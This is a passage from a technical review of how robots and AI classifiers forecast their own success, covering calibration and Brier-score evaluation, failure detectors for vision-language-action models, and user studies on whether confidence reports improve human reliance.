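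The two findings are compatible, because a forecast can match the average success rate without separating good runs from bad ones. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, show this with a constant forecast, which had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared on a model called π0.5:

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | Failures ranked above successes |
|---|---|---|---|
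| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 50% |
| Logistic regression on internal features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 73% |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 88% |

VLAConf estimates how familiar a situation is. During training, it assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to every step of every successful demonstration, and a network learns to predict the list from the robot's internal features. If a situation occurs once, the network can learn its list exactly, but if it occurs n times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, whose squared size shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A large output therefore signals an unfamiliar situation. A final step uses labelled successes and failures to convert this signal into a probability.

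In a simulated test, briefly handing control to an expert policy in the 10 per cent of runs with the lowest confidence raised the success rate from 88.7 to 94.7 per cent. Random handovers in 9 per cent of runs gave a success rate of 89.7 per cent. But Huang and colleagues chose the low-confidence runs after seeing each complete recording, which a robot in operation could not do.

Their results on a real robot arm are much weaker:

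| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Score of a constant forecast at the task's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

On all three real-robot tasks, the signal scored slightly worse than constantly predicting the success rate would have. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the signal remains informative on real robots.

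Other detectors only raise an alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It checks whether the network's internal features are far from those in its training data and whether successive movement plans contradict each other. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn the signs of trouble and not the aftermath. Its threshold is set to limit both false alarms and missed failures, and both limits held in every certified experimental run under the original conditions. On unseen tasks, where calibration and test runs are no longer exchangeable, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of certified runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for earlier methods.

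## Scoring competence reports against what happened

A robot can be bad at a task and still predict its own results well. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, illustrate this with two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, so its driver knows when to take over. The other performs better overall but fails at random. They consider the first system safer. However, a robot that fails every time is also perfectly predictable, so evaluators need to measure both how well a robot does the task and how well it forecasts its results.

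### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A robot's forecasts are calibrated if the tasks it gives a 70 per cent chance succeed 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other figure it reports. They discriminate if tasks that succeed get higher forecasts than tasks that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

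The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, reflects both properties. Suppose half of a truck's runs are easy and half are hard, and it completes 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. The table compares four ways the truck could forecast its results. The last column is based on a dispatcher who gains 1 point per delivery, loses 3 per lost truck, and approves only runs with a forecast above 75 per cent.

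| Forecast on easy runs | Forecast on hard runs | Average calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Points per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 90% | 0.09 | 30 |
| 60% | 40% | 30 points | 90% | 0.18 | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 9 points | 90% | 0.098 | 30 |

The constant forecast of 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among runs. The forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent rank the runs correctly but are so underconfident that the dispatcher cancels every run. Forecasts of 99 and 1 per cent are overconfident, but here the dispatcher still approves the right runs. If a lost truck cost 50 times what a delivery earns, the break-even point would be 98 per cent. The dispatcher would then approve the easy runs because of the 99 per cent forecast and lose 205 points per 100 runs.

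Evaluators should compare a Brier score with q(1 − q), the score of a constant forecast equal to the success rate, q. In an invented example, Pacchiardi and colleagues compare a system that succeeds on 66 per cent of tasks, with a Brier score of 0.132, and one that succeeds on 50 per cent, with a score of 0.029. Constant forecasts would score 0.224 and 0.25, so the actual forecasts reduce the error by 41 per cent for the more successful system and 88 per cent for the less successful one.

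### Turning a score into a prediction

A stated probability of success is easy to score against the result of a run, as long as the forecast and the test use the same definition of success. *FireWorldBench* (2026), which tests AI models on how fires behave, counts an answer as a success only if every part is right. A model that is confident in an answer with eight of nine parts right gets a heavy penalty. That penalty is fair only if the model was forecasting a perfect answer rather than a mostly correct one. The same problem arises when an autonomous truck reports its chance of success to a dispatcher and nobody has decided whether a late delivery counts.

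Most outcome-assessment scores are not probabilities. In the earlier example with four ranked results, the truck had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the looser standard and scored 0.81 on the scale from 0 to 1. It had a 50 per cent chance of meeting the stricter standard and scored 0.38. The first score is close to the probability by coincidence, and the second is 12 points too low. Only the version with the power 0, which ignores margins, converts exactly to a chance of success, which is (I_O + 1)/2.

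For the other versions, evaluators can record the score before each of many runs and work out how often the truck succeeded at each level. They need to do the same for verbal labels. In the 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues, "good" covered every score from 0.25 to 0.75. If the truck succeeded on 30 of 40 runs with that label, evaluators could treat the label as a forecast of a 75 per cent chance of success and test it on new runs.

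Solver quality predicts how one planner compares with another, so the truck's success or failure cannot test it directly. But the two planners' reward distributions imply a forecast that can be tested. In the earlier example, the truck's planner averaged 8 points and the trusted planner 10, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the rewards are independent and follow bell curves, the truck's planner has a 24 per cent chance of scoring higher on a single run. Evaluators could test this by running both planners on a sample of tasks and counting how often the truck's planner scored higher. Israelsen and colleagues agree that the Brier score could apply to solver quality and model validity if suitable data existed, but leave this to future work.

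A weaker check is whether higher scores tend to go with better results. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) tests a competence score for a neural network that plans a car's path. The score was related to the network's actual error overall, but in one case the score was low even though the network correctly predicted that the car would stay behind a stationary vehicle. An overall relationship like this supports using the score to rank situations, but the operator can't read the score as a probability of success.

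### DARPA's four criteria

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme asked its contractors to measure four properties. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports results from one contractor, BAE Systems. Its system assessed a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and darkness, and trained the network on half of them.

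| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include everything that influences competence? | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each influence right? | 90% for predicting a single strategy, 100% for predicting the mix of strategies |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competence accurately? | 80% with a few broad conditions, 99% with detailed ones |
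| Reliability | Does the system maintain the stated level of competence? | No figure |

A "strategy" here is a group of similar activity patterns inside the network. Predicting strategies is narrower than the programme's question about correctness, because a system could predict which pattern will occur without knowing whether it leads to a good distance estimate.

The fidelity figures are hard to interpret because Planer and Sierchio say they used the Brier score, for which lower is better, but report percentages for which higher is better. If they subtracted the score from 1, 80 per cent corresponds to a Brier score of 0.20, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent would get 75 per cent. Coverage is easier to measure in a simulator, where the researchers choose the conditions, than on a real road, where nobody has a complete list of them.

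For reliability, they give only an example requirement, that in sunshine the network must detect 99 per cent of obstacles in time to avoid them. Meeting it depends on how well the car drives as well as how well it assesses itself, so a car with excellent forecasts of its own performance could still fail by driving poorly.

The programme's organisers wanted these measurements from agents that did not use their competence reports to improve their performance. If a truck calls for help whenever it forecasts failure, and the help works, its correct forecasts will look wrong. Dispatchers create a similar problem when they cancel every run with a low forecast, because those runs then have no results to compare with the forecasts. Evaluators need to let some of these runs go ahead, preferably where a failure would do little harm.

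### Other measures of self-assessment

Norton, Admoni and colleagues, in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, define proficiency by the chance and extent of success, within a time limit, across a set of environments and relative to a standard. They collect measures of self-assessment from several fields and warn that some have had little testing. Five of them compare a robot's assessment with what happened:

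| Measure | What evaluators calculate |
|---|---|
| Alignment of uncertainty and performance | The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the robot's actual results |
| Risk-averse reward | Total points when the robot can succeed, fail or decline each task |
| Accuracy–rejection curve | Accuracy on the tasks the robot accepts, as it declines more of them |
| Predicted and actual completion time | The error in the robot's time estimate |
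| Forecasting time | How long before a failure the robot predicts it |

The points column in the earlier table is a risk-averse reward. It combines task performance with self-assessment, as an operator's decisions do, but the score depends on how many points each result is assigned. A robot that declines every run can also outscore one that accepts too many. With the same points, accepting all 100 runs would score −100.

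The accuracy–rejection curve can be drawn without deciding how bad a failure is. If the truck in the earlier example declines the hard half of its runs, its success rate rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise the curve by the largest share of tasks a system can accept while keeping its error rate below a limit. If the limit is 20 per cent, the truck with forecasts of 90 and 10 per cent can accept half its runs. The truck with the constant forecast can accept none, because its forecasts do not separate its good runs from its bad ones.

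It matters when a forecast is made during a run. A truck that correctly predicts its capture one second beforehand may get a good Brier score, but the dispatcher has no time to act on the forecast.

### Predicting whether the assessment is correct

A self-assessment may be reliable in some situations and unreliable in others. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) trained a second model to distinguish these situations. They started with assumption-alignment tracking, which estimates a robot's chance of success by checking whether its designers' assumptions hold. They treated estimates above 50 per cent as forecasts of success and those below as forecasts of failure. The second model estimates the probability that each forecast is correct.

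It uses four inputs. The first is the average distance between the current assumption scores and the most similar ones in the training data, since a forecast should be better in familiar situations. The second is the probability that the original assessment assigned to its forecast. The last two measure the task's progress by the share the robot has completed and by its performance so far relative to a reference value. The paper describes this value as the performance standard, but its formula uses the predicted final performance.

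They tested the model on two tasks from their earlier work, a simulated robot driving to its charger and a Sawyer arm arranging nine blocks:

| Method | Charger: AUC | Charger: calibration error | Blocks: AUC | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assessment | 91.6% | 9.2% | 77.4% | 24.4% |
| Original assessment with more training data | 98.5% | 3.9% | 88.6% | 17.1% |
| Second-level assessment | 93.9% | 0.7% | 94.8% | 2.6% |

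To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten equal ranges and averaged the gap between the forecast and the observed rate, weighting each range by its number of samples. They also tried Platt calibration and isotonic regression, two standard ways to adjust probabilities to match past results. On the charger task, these cut the calibration error to 0.7 and 1.3 per cent but barely changed the AUC. Such corrections can turn forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent into 90 and 10, but they keep the forecasts in the same order, so they cannot make a constant forecast discriminate between outcomes.

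In the table, the AUC for the original assessment measures how well it separates successes from failures, while the AUC for the second-level model measures how well that model separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones. The rise from 77.4 to 94.8 per cent therefore does not show that the arm became better at predicting its own success. A fairer test would combine the two levels into a single probability of success. If a forecast is 80 per cent likely to be correct, the chance of success is 80 per cent when the forecast is success and 20 per cent when it is failure. Evaluators could compare how well these probabilities and the original ones predict success, but Cao and colleagues leave the combination to future work.

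All four inputs helped on the charger task. For the blocks, adding the original assessment's probability to the other three inputs raised the AUC only from 94.1 to 94.8 per cent, so the arm's stated confidence added little information about whether its forecast was right. The arm's 5,612 test samples are also weaker evidence than that many separate runs would be, because each sample is one moment in a run and the earlier study that supplied the data had only 60 runs. The method also needs extra training data and a measure of progress, which can be hard to define for a complex task.

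### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a truck reports a 95 per cent chance of success, and an evaluator wants to rule out a true rate of 90 per cent. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the usual approximation. With p₀ for the rate to rule out and p₁ for the actual rate, the number of runs is at least

N = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀))²

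With these two constants, a truck whose true rate is p₀ has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one whose true rate is p₁ has an 80 per cent chance.

| Rate to rule out | Actual rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 26 |
| 90% | 95% | 184 |
| 98% | 99% | 987 |

Telling 90 per cent from 95 per cent therefore takes about 185 runs. The handbook recommends a correction that adds another 20. A test for differences in either direction needs about 240 runs before that correction. All of these runs must have the same forecast. If the truck reports 95 per cent on only one run in four, the evaluator needs about 740 runs to collect 185 with that forecast.

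Small tests also make good forecasts look miscalibrated. If a truck correctly forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success, its observed success rate over ten runs will differ from the forecast by 7 percentage points on average, by chance. Over 100 runs, the average difference falls to about 2.4 points. An evaluator who sorts 100 runs into ten forecast ranges should therefore expect a noticeable calibration error even from a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

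### Good averages and rare conditions

An average score can look acceptable even when the forecasts are worse than useless in some conditions. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* gives separate Brier scores, where lower is better, for balancing a pole with and without random noise in the controls. The Gaussian network averaged 0.218, better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would score. But it scored 0.123 without noise and 0.313 with it, so an operator would have done better to ignore its forecasts when the controls were noisy.

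Those two conditions counted equally towards the average, but a rare condition affects it much less. Suppose a truck always forecasts a 95 per cent chance of success, which is right on clear nights, but it succeeds on only 20 per cent of foggy ones. If 2 nights in 100 are foggy, its overall success rate is 93.5 per cent and its Brier score is 0.061, compared with 0.048 on clear nights alone. By the same approximation, an evaluator would need about 1,400 ordinary runs to detect that the overall success rate was below 95 per cent.

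Five runs in fog would probably be enough to expose the error in the forecast. The probability of three or more failures would be about 0.1 per cent if the forecast of 95 per cent success were right, but it is 94 per cent at the truck's real success rate in fog. Evaluators should therefore test unusual conditions deliberately and report the results for each one separately, although they can only test conditions they have thought of.

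## Testing whether competence reports improve reliance

An accurate forecast of how a truck will perform doesn't help a dispatcher who ignores it, and people often prefer their own judgement even when money depends on the answer. Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn (2016), in *The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information*, cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in images. They could then replace their own answers with an automated aid's, but more than 80 per cent preferred their own.

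### What a fair test needs

A test of competence reports needs a mix of tasks that the system can and cannot do. If an autonomous truck would succeed on every run, any message that made dispatchers more willing to send it out would look helpful. The test also needs one group that gets no reports and another that gets reports unrelated to the truck's chance of success. Without the uninformative reports, researchers cannot tell whether people benefited from the information or just paid more attention because a message appeared on the screen.

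Suppose three groups of dispatchers each face 100 runs, of which 70 would succeed. They gain 1 point for each delivery, lose 3 for each lost truck and score 0 for cancelling a run.

| Group | Deliveries | Lost trucks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 42 | 18 | −12 |
| Random reports | 56 | 24 | −16 |
| Accurate reports | 56 | 6 | 38 |

In this invented example, random and accurate reports both raise deliveries from 42 to 56, so researchers who counted only deliveries would conclude that the two work equally well. They might conclude the same if they only asked people how much they trusted the truck, because a group that approves more runs probably trusts it more. The test therefore has to record both kinds of mistake, approving runs that fail and cancelling runs that would have succeeded.

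An uninformative report can be constant rather than random. In a trial with 130 people who monitored an image classifier, Harris compared a calibrated classifier with one that displayed high confidence whether or not it was right. A constant report like this is useful for testing whether encouragement alone changes behaviour.

People's choices are a better test of reliance than their opinions of a system. *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people who saw only a robot's confidence felt that they understood how it made decisions, although the confidence figures contained no information about that. Sheidlower and colleagues asked people to predict whether household robots would succeed or fail. Such predictions are more informative than opinions, but they still don't show what people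 would do if a wrong decision had consequences for them.

### Approving or cancelling the doughnut run

The largest trial of FaMSeC reports used a simple simulation of the doughnut delivery. Israelsen and colleagues describe how 255 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, acted as dispatchers. They saw randomly generated maps, on which the destination and the starting points of the truck and the gang varied, and authorised or cancelled each run. Some participants saw a verbal report of outcome assessment, some a report of solver quality, some both and some neither. The truck's planner was the same in every group. Participants earned money when an approved run succeeded, and paid a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck and a light one for cancelling.

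The group with both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, and its members said they trusted the planner slightly more. Israelsen and colleagues do not report the size of either effect or the number of trucks lost. The losses matter because dispatchers can complete more deliveries simply by approving more runs. The heavy penalty for captures discouraged this, but readers would need the losses or the total earnings to tell whether the group chose its runs better.

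Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a good sign, because the delivery task was difficult and a large rise would have been out of proportion to what the truck could do. But the presence of any report could also raise trust slightly, and they don't describe a group in this trial that received random reports, which could have ruled this out.

It is also unclear why both reports should work better than outcome assessment alone. The predicted outcomes should already reflect any poor planning, and these participants could not respond to a low solver-quality score by giving the planner more time. Participants may have been more convinced by two reports that agreed than by a single report, or they may have thought harder about runs where the reports disagreed.

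### Sharing control with a robot

The 2022 navigation study by Conlon and colleagues gave participants more control. They recruited 155 people through Mechanical Turk to guide a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long. Participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort, and could switch between the two driving modes at any time. Falling into a crater ended the task. When the robot was driving itself, debris could send it onto a neighbouring square. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored, so participants could not see most of the hazards ahead.

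Each participant did about eight tasks, half of them without a report. For the other half, some participants saw reports that the software computed from simulations of the task, and others saw labels drawn at random from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers also varied the driving by giving some participants a robot that followed its best policy and others one that chose its direction at random about half the time. Participants didn't know which kind of report or robot they had.

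Participants started every task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each manual move. Letting the robot drive therefore gave a higher expected score than aborting if its chance of success was above 40 per cent. Someone who drove the robot safely for 30 moves kept 2 points, the same as if they had aborted at the start. The strategy that scored highest was usually to let the robot drive and take over briefly near a hazard.

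The table gives two kinds of effect size. Cramér's V measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, and Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Task outcomes | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Good driving or half-random driving | Fewer failures with good driving, V = 0.35 | Higher with good driving, d = 1.0 for reliability and 1.13 for capability |
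| Computed reports or no reports | Fewer failures with reports, V = 0.22 as printed | No significant difference, p = 0.25 for reliability and 0.06 for capability |

Conlon and colleagues print too large an effect size for the reports' effect on outcomes. Their chi-square of 19.8 for 904 tasks gives a Cramér's V of about 0.15 for this comparison (the square root of 19.8/904), which is a small effect. Their test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several. The finding is fairly robust to this problem, because even half the chi-square would give a p-value of 0.007.

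The trust results have a similar weakness. Participants filled in two questionnaires each, about 310 in total, but the statistical test for driving quality has about 1,150 degrees of freedom, so the researchers apparently counted each questionnaire several times. Counting each one once would still leave a large effect of good driving, but would make the effect of the reports even less significant. Based on the printed figures, the reports raised trust by at most about 0.1 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the effect of good driving.

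Participants also aborted more often when they saw a report, so the drop in failures doesn't necessarily mean they made better decisions. Aborting a doomed task saves 2 points, but aborting one that would have succeeded without manual moves loses 3. The paper doesn't give the bonus points, which would show whether the extra aborts were worthwhile. The reports may also have been less accurate than the researchers intended. As the paper describes the method, the software simulated the best policy even for the robot that moved at random half the time, so some of the "computed" reports were based on better driving than participants saw.

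### What random reports changed

About 330 of the tasks had random reports. Conlon and colleagues plotted the outcomes of these tasks but left them out of their significance tests, so the tests show that computed reports were better than no reports, but not whether they were better than random ones.

They did include the random reports in an analysis of who drove. Their measure, control proportion, is robot moves minus human moves, divided by total moves. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, it is 0.5. People did more of the driving when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better, and they tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. Each person saw only about four reports, too few to discover that the labels were random.

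A 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues, which Verame and colleagues describe, had a similar result. People supervising a moving robot took more control whenever its displayed confidence dropped, even though its reliability had not changed. Both experiments show that reports can influence what people do, but whether this helps depends on how accurate the reports are.

Control proportion is also a crude measure of good judgement. Someone who takes over for five moves beside a crater and lets the robot make the other 35 has a control proportion of 0.75. Someone who takes over for five moves on safe ground and then lets the robot drive into the crater could have the same value. Conlon and colleagues recorded the position of every move, so researchers could compare where people took over with where the robot was likely to fail.

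Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, report that self-assessments improved performance and choices of control, and increased trust. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both navigation papers under one study of 155 people, so this is not an independent confirmation. In the other paper's tests, the increase in trust was not significant.

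Israelsen and colleagues also say that a follow-up with a physical robot, in which success and failure had visible consequences, had similar findings. But the only test with an operator in the paper they cite is the ten-run demonstration with a cardboard box, which had no comparison group and so can't confirm the online results.

### Better confidence for the same classifier

Two image classifiers can be equally accurate but differ in how well they predict their own mistakes. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) used this difference to test the quality of self-assessment separately from performance. Both classifiers labelled 80 per cent of images correctly. One took its confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second network trained to predict whether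 the label was correct.

Each participant worked with both classifiers, labelling 50 images with each. The screen showed the image and a message stating whether the classifier needed assistance. The participant had five seconds to decide whether to supply a label, without seeing the classifier's label. Afterwards, the screen showed the classifier's label and confidence, and the participant rated their trust in it. The participant and classifier, as a team, scored 100 points for an image if the participant helped when the classifier was wrong or did not help when it was right, and 0 otherwise.

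The classifier asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold, initially 50 per cent. If the person declined a request, the threshold dropped by five points, so the classifier asked less often. If the person stepped in uninvited, it rose by five. Eight people took part in this version, with these average results:

| Measure, per 50 images | Ordinary confidence | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
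| Unneeded interventions | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors that the person let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Correct final labels | 90% | 95% |

The learned confidence reduced both kinds of mistake, so people did not simply intervene less. The two kinds add up to 14.1 wrong decisions with the ordinary classifier and 6.5 with the one that had learned confidence. Someone who never intervened would have made ten, one for each of the classifier's errors. By the game's scoring, participants with the ordinary classifier therefore did worse than if they had never intervened, although their help raised the share of correct labels from 80 to 90 per cent.

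Stated trust was about 34 per cent higher with the learned confidence, a large effect (d = 1.93). Part of this rise was deserved, because the classifier's requests for help were more reliable, although it was no more accurate. In another round with eight people, the software used predicted trust and a small neural network to decide when to ask for help. Trust was about 52 per cent higher with the learned confidence, and both kinds of mistake were again less common.

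All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, which ran the study, and had experience with AI. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to people with less experience. The trial had no group without confidence information, so it shows that good self-assessment is better than poor, but not how either compares with none. The two classifiers differed in both their requests for help and the confidence they displayed afterwards, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

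### Image labels that people could check

*Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021) found that displaying the classifier's confidence had almost no effect. The 74 participants, mostly university students in Glasgow, each judged 160 images labelled by the classifier AlexNet, and could keep or replace each label. The researchers chose the images so that half the labels were wrong, and they cropped and blurred half the images to make the labels harder to check. Participants saw four displays in random order: no confidence; a red, yellow or green label; a percentage; and a bar graph of the five most probable labels.

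| Display | Average trust (0–100) | Labels accepted | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 |
| Colour | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 |
| Bar graph | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 |

Trust did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.18). The type of display had a small overall effect on acceptance, but no two displays differed significantly. Yet 93 per cent of participants preferred one of the displays that showed confidence, and half chose the bar graph as their favourite, although it took the most time.

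The confidence display did not help people tell correct labels from wrong ones. This matters more than the lack of a rise in average trust, because a classifier that is wrong half the time does not deserve more trust overall. A good display would raise trust in its correct labels and lower trust in its wrong ones. With clear images, people accepted 87 per cent of correct labels and 7 per cent of wrong ones. With unclear images, they accepted 60 per cent of correct labels and 31 per cent of wrong ones, which left plenty of room for improvement.

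Ingram and colleagues suggest that the task was easy enough for people to do alone, or that the classifier's frequent mistakes outweighed any benefit from the displays. Warmsley and colleagues blame the confidence measure, which was the same kind of label probability that their own ordinary classifier used. Warmsley's trial supports this explanation but does not prove it, because the tasks also differed. Ingram's participants saw the classifier's label before they decided, so they could compare it with the image. The HRL participants saw only the image and had to guess whether the classifier would get it right, so its request for help gave them information they could not get from the image.

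### A rescue robot with random confidence

Wolff recruited 66 volunteers for a search-and-rescue game in Roblox, an online gaming platform. Each participant directed a robot through a damaged building to find up to 20 victims per mission. For each victim, the robot recommended no action, a first-aid kit, a medical team or an evacuation. A trained experimenter secretly played the robot. Participants knew that 70 per cent of its recommendations would be right, and they could detect the wrong ones from clues such as dust or fire. Each participant did one mission with confidence information and one without.

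The thesis abstract reports higher trust when people saw the system's confidence, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.121). On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.34 with the confidence display and 5.20 without it in one mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the other. Wolff acknowledges that the sample was too small, and the printed statistics suggest that the test included only about 50 of the 66 people. An unplanned analysis found higher trust when the display was graphical than when it was text, but Wolff notes that reading the text may also have increased people's workload.

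Participants followed between 70 and 72 per cent of the recommendations, with or without confidence. Wolff considers this appropriate because the robot was right 70 per cent of the time, but the rate does not show which recommendations they followed. If the robot makes 20 recommendations and 14 are right, a person can follow 14 of them in very different ways:

| Choice of 14 recommendations | Right ones followed | Wrong ones followed | Good decisions out of 20 |
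|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| At random | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.6 |
| Worst possible | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The confidence figures could not have helped participants decide which recommendations to follow. They averaged 70 per cent over a mission, but Wolff randomised the figure for each victim, so high-confidence recommendations were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones. Participants who ignored the figures therefore behaved sensibly. Because the experiment in effect compared random reports with no reports, its finding of no clear effect on reliance is weak evidence against competence reports.

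### More use of a document reader

Verame and colleagues studied whether displaying confidence makes people use a system they are free to ignore. Their 60 participants could correct the grammar of short English texts or work on handwritten documents that a program had apparently typed up. They could check each typed document for errors, accept it unread or leave it. The handwritten texts were in Filipino, which none of the participants knew, so they had to check the typed versions against them letter by letter. A researcher had in fact typed the documents in advance and added the errors. Documents with "very low" confidence had 2.3 errors on average, and those with "very high" confidence had 0.16.

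Half the participants saw the confidence levels. The researchers also varied the pay, with ten people in each of the six groups. The table shows how many typed documents each group completed:

| Payment | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| £6, whatever the results | 50 | 94 |
| 50p per correct document, 20p per correct grammar task | 184 | 194 |
| 20p per correct document, 50p per correct grammar task | 28 | 66 |

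Showing people confidence information significantly increased the share of typed documents in their work and the share of tasks they completed by accepting a document without reading it. In the bottom row, people with confidence information completed more than twice as many documents as people without it, even though grammar tasks paid more and usually took less time. Greater use of a system is therefore not always in the user's interest.

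Across all groups, the documents that people accepted unread were almost as likely to be correct as those they reviewed (79 per cent compared with 82 per cent). The reviewed documents probably contained more errors to begin with, because when people could see the confidence levels, most of the documents they accepted unread were rated "high" or "very high". Accepting a document unread also saved most of the 50 seconds or so that a review took.

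Even so, showing confidence levels did not significantly change the share of correct work, the time per task or the money people earned. One reason may be that earnings were capped at £10. People with better-paid grammar tasks earned £9.52 on average and those with better-paid documents £8.65, so there was little room for improvement. In interviews, some participants also said they chose harder tasks because they enjoyed the challenge. Of the 30 people who could see the confidence levels, 13 did not use them, including six who did only grammar tasks.

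### What may separate the results

The six trials measured different things in different settings, so nobody can attribute their results to a single cause. The table compares the features most likely to matter.

| Trial | Link between confidence and success | Other evidence for the operator | Cost of a mistake | Effect on choices | Effect on stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery truck, Israelsen and colleagues | Computed from simulations and a comparison of planners | Map of the run | Money | More deliveries with both reports | Slightly higher |
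| Navigation, Conlon and colleagues | Computed from simulations | Nearby squares only | Money | Fewer failures, more aborts | Not significant |
| Requests for help, Warmsley and colleagues | Strong for the learned version | The image, but not the label | Team score | Fewer mistakes of both kinds | 34 to 52% higher |
| Image labels, Ingram and colleagues | Label probability | The image and the label | None | Almost none | Not significant |
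| Search and rescue, Wolff | Random for each victim | Dust, fire and other clues | Game score | None found | Not significant |
| Document reader, Verame and colleagues | Rough | The handwritten original | Money in four of six groups | More use, no better results | Not measured |

The most convincing explanation is the accuracy of the confidence for each case. A figure that is correct only on average, as in the rescue game, adds nothing once people know the robot's success rate. Verame and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment by McGuirl and Sarter that compared the two kinds of information. Pilots who saw constantly updated confidence completed their flights without failures and estimated the system's accuracy better than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

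Even an accurate report is less useful when people have another way to judge the case. The navigation and HRL participants had little else to help them predict whether the system would succeed, and both groups changed their behaviour. Ingram's participants could check clear images at a glance. The results for unclear images are harder to explain this way, since people often could not identify them, and the quality of the reported confidence may have mattered more for those images.

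Feedback helps people learn how reliable a report is. The HRL participants saw the classifier's label and confidence after each of 50 decisions, which gave them many chances to notice that one classifier's confidence was more reliable. In the document experiment, participants got immediate feedback on their work but no explanation of the confidence levels, and 17 of the 30 concluded that high confidence meant an accurate document. Participants in the navigation study had only four tasks with reports, which left little time for such learning.

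There is less evidence about how stakes affect reliance. Ingram's participants lost nothing by accepting a wrong label, which may have made them less interested in the reported confidence, but they still rejected nearly all the clearly wrong labels. Verame and colleagues varied the payments and found that money strongly affected which tasks people chose. It did not significantly change the effect of the confidence display, although groups of ten are too small to rule out a change.

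Reports can also take up time and attention. Verame and colleagues cite work by Rukzio and colleagues on a program that filled in forms automatically. When it displayed its confidence, people worked more slowly and made more errors because they kept rechecking the low-confidence fields. Adaptive displays are meant to reduce this burden. Warmsley and colleagues describe one by Fukuchi and Yamada that showed confidence only when it was likely to improve people's reliance, and that avoided over- and under-reliance with fewer messages.

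### Online games and working dispatchers

Mechanical Turk participants learn a game from a few pages of instructions and play it briefly. This makes them reasonable stand-ins for a passenger choosing a self-driving car, but less so for a dispatcher who has supervised the same trucks for years. An experienced dispatcher may gain less from a report because they already know which roads are dangerous, or more because they have had time to learn how often "good confidence" ends in a lost truck. Trials with untrained people cannot show which effect is larger.

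The games also leave out most of a dispatcher's other work. Participants watched one robot or one image at a time, but a dispatcher might supervise several trucks and answer the phone. A busy dispatcher might depend more on competence reports, or might stop reading them.

Small bonuses poorly reproduce the stakes of losing a real truck, and they may also exaggerate people's interest in the result. Verame and colleagues warn that the experiment may feel like a game, so participants try to win as much as they can. Wolff, by contrast, noticed that many people hurried through the questionnaires, which makes small differences in stated trust even harder to interpret.

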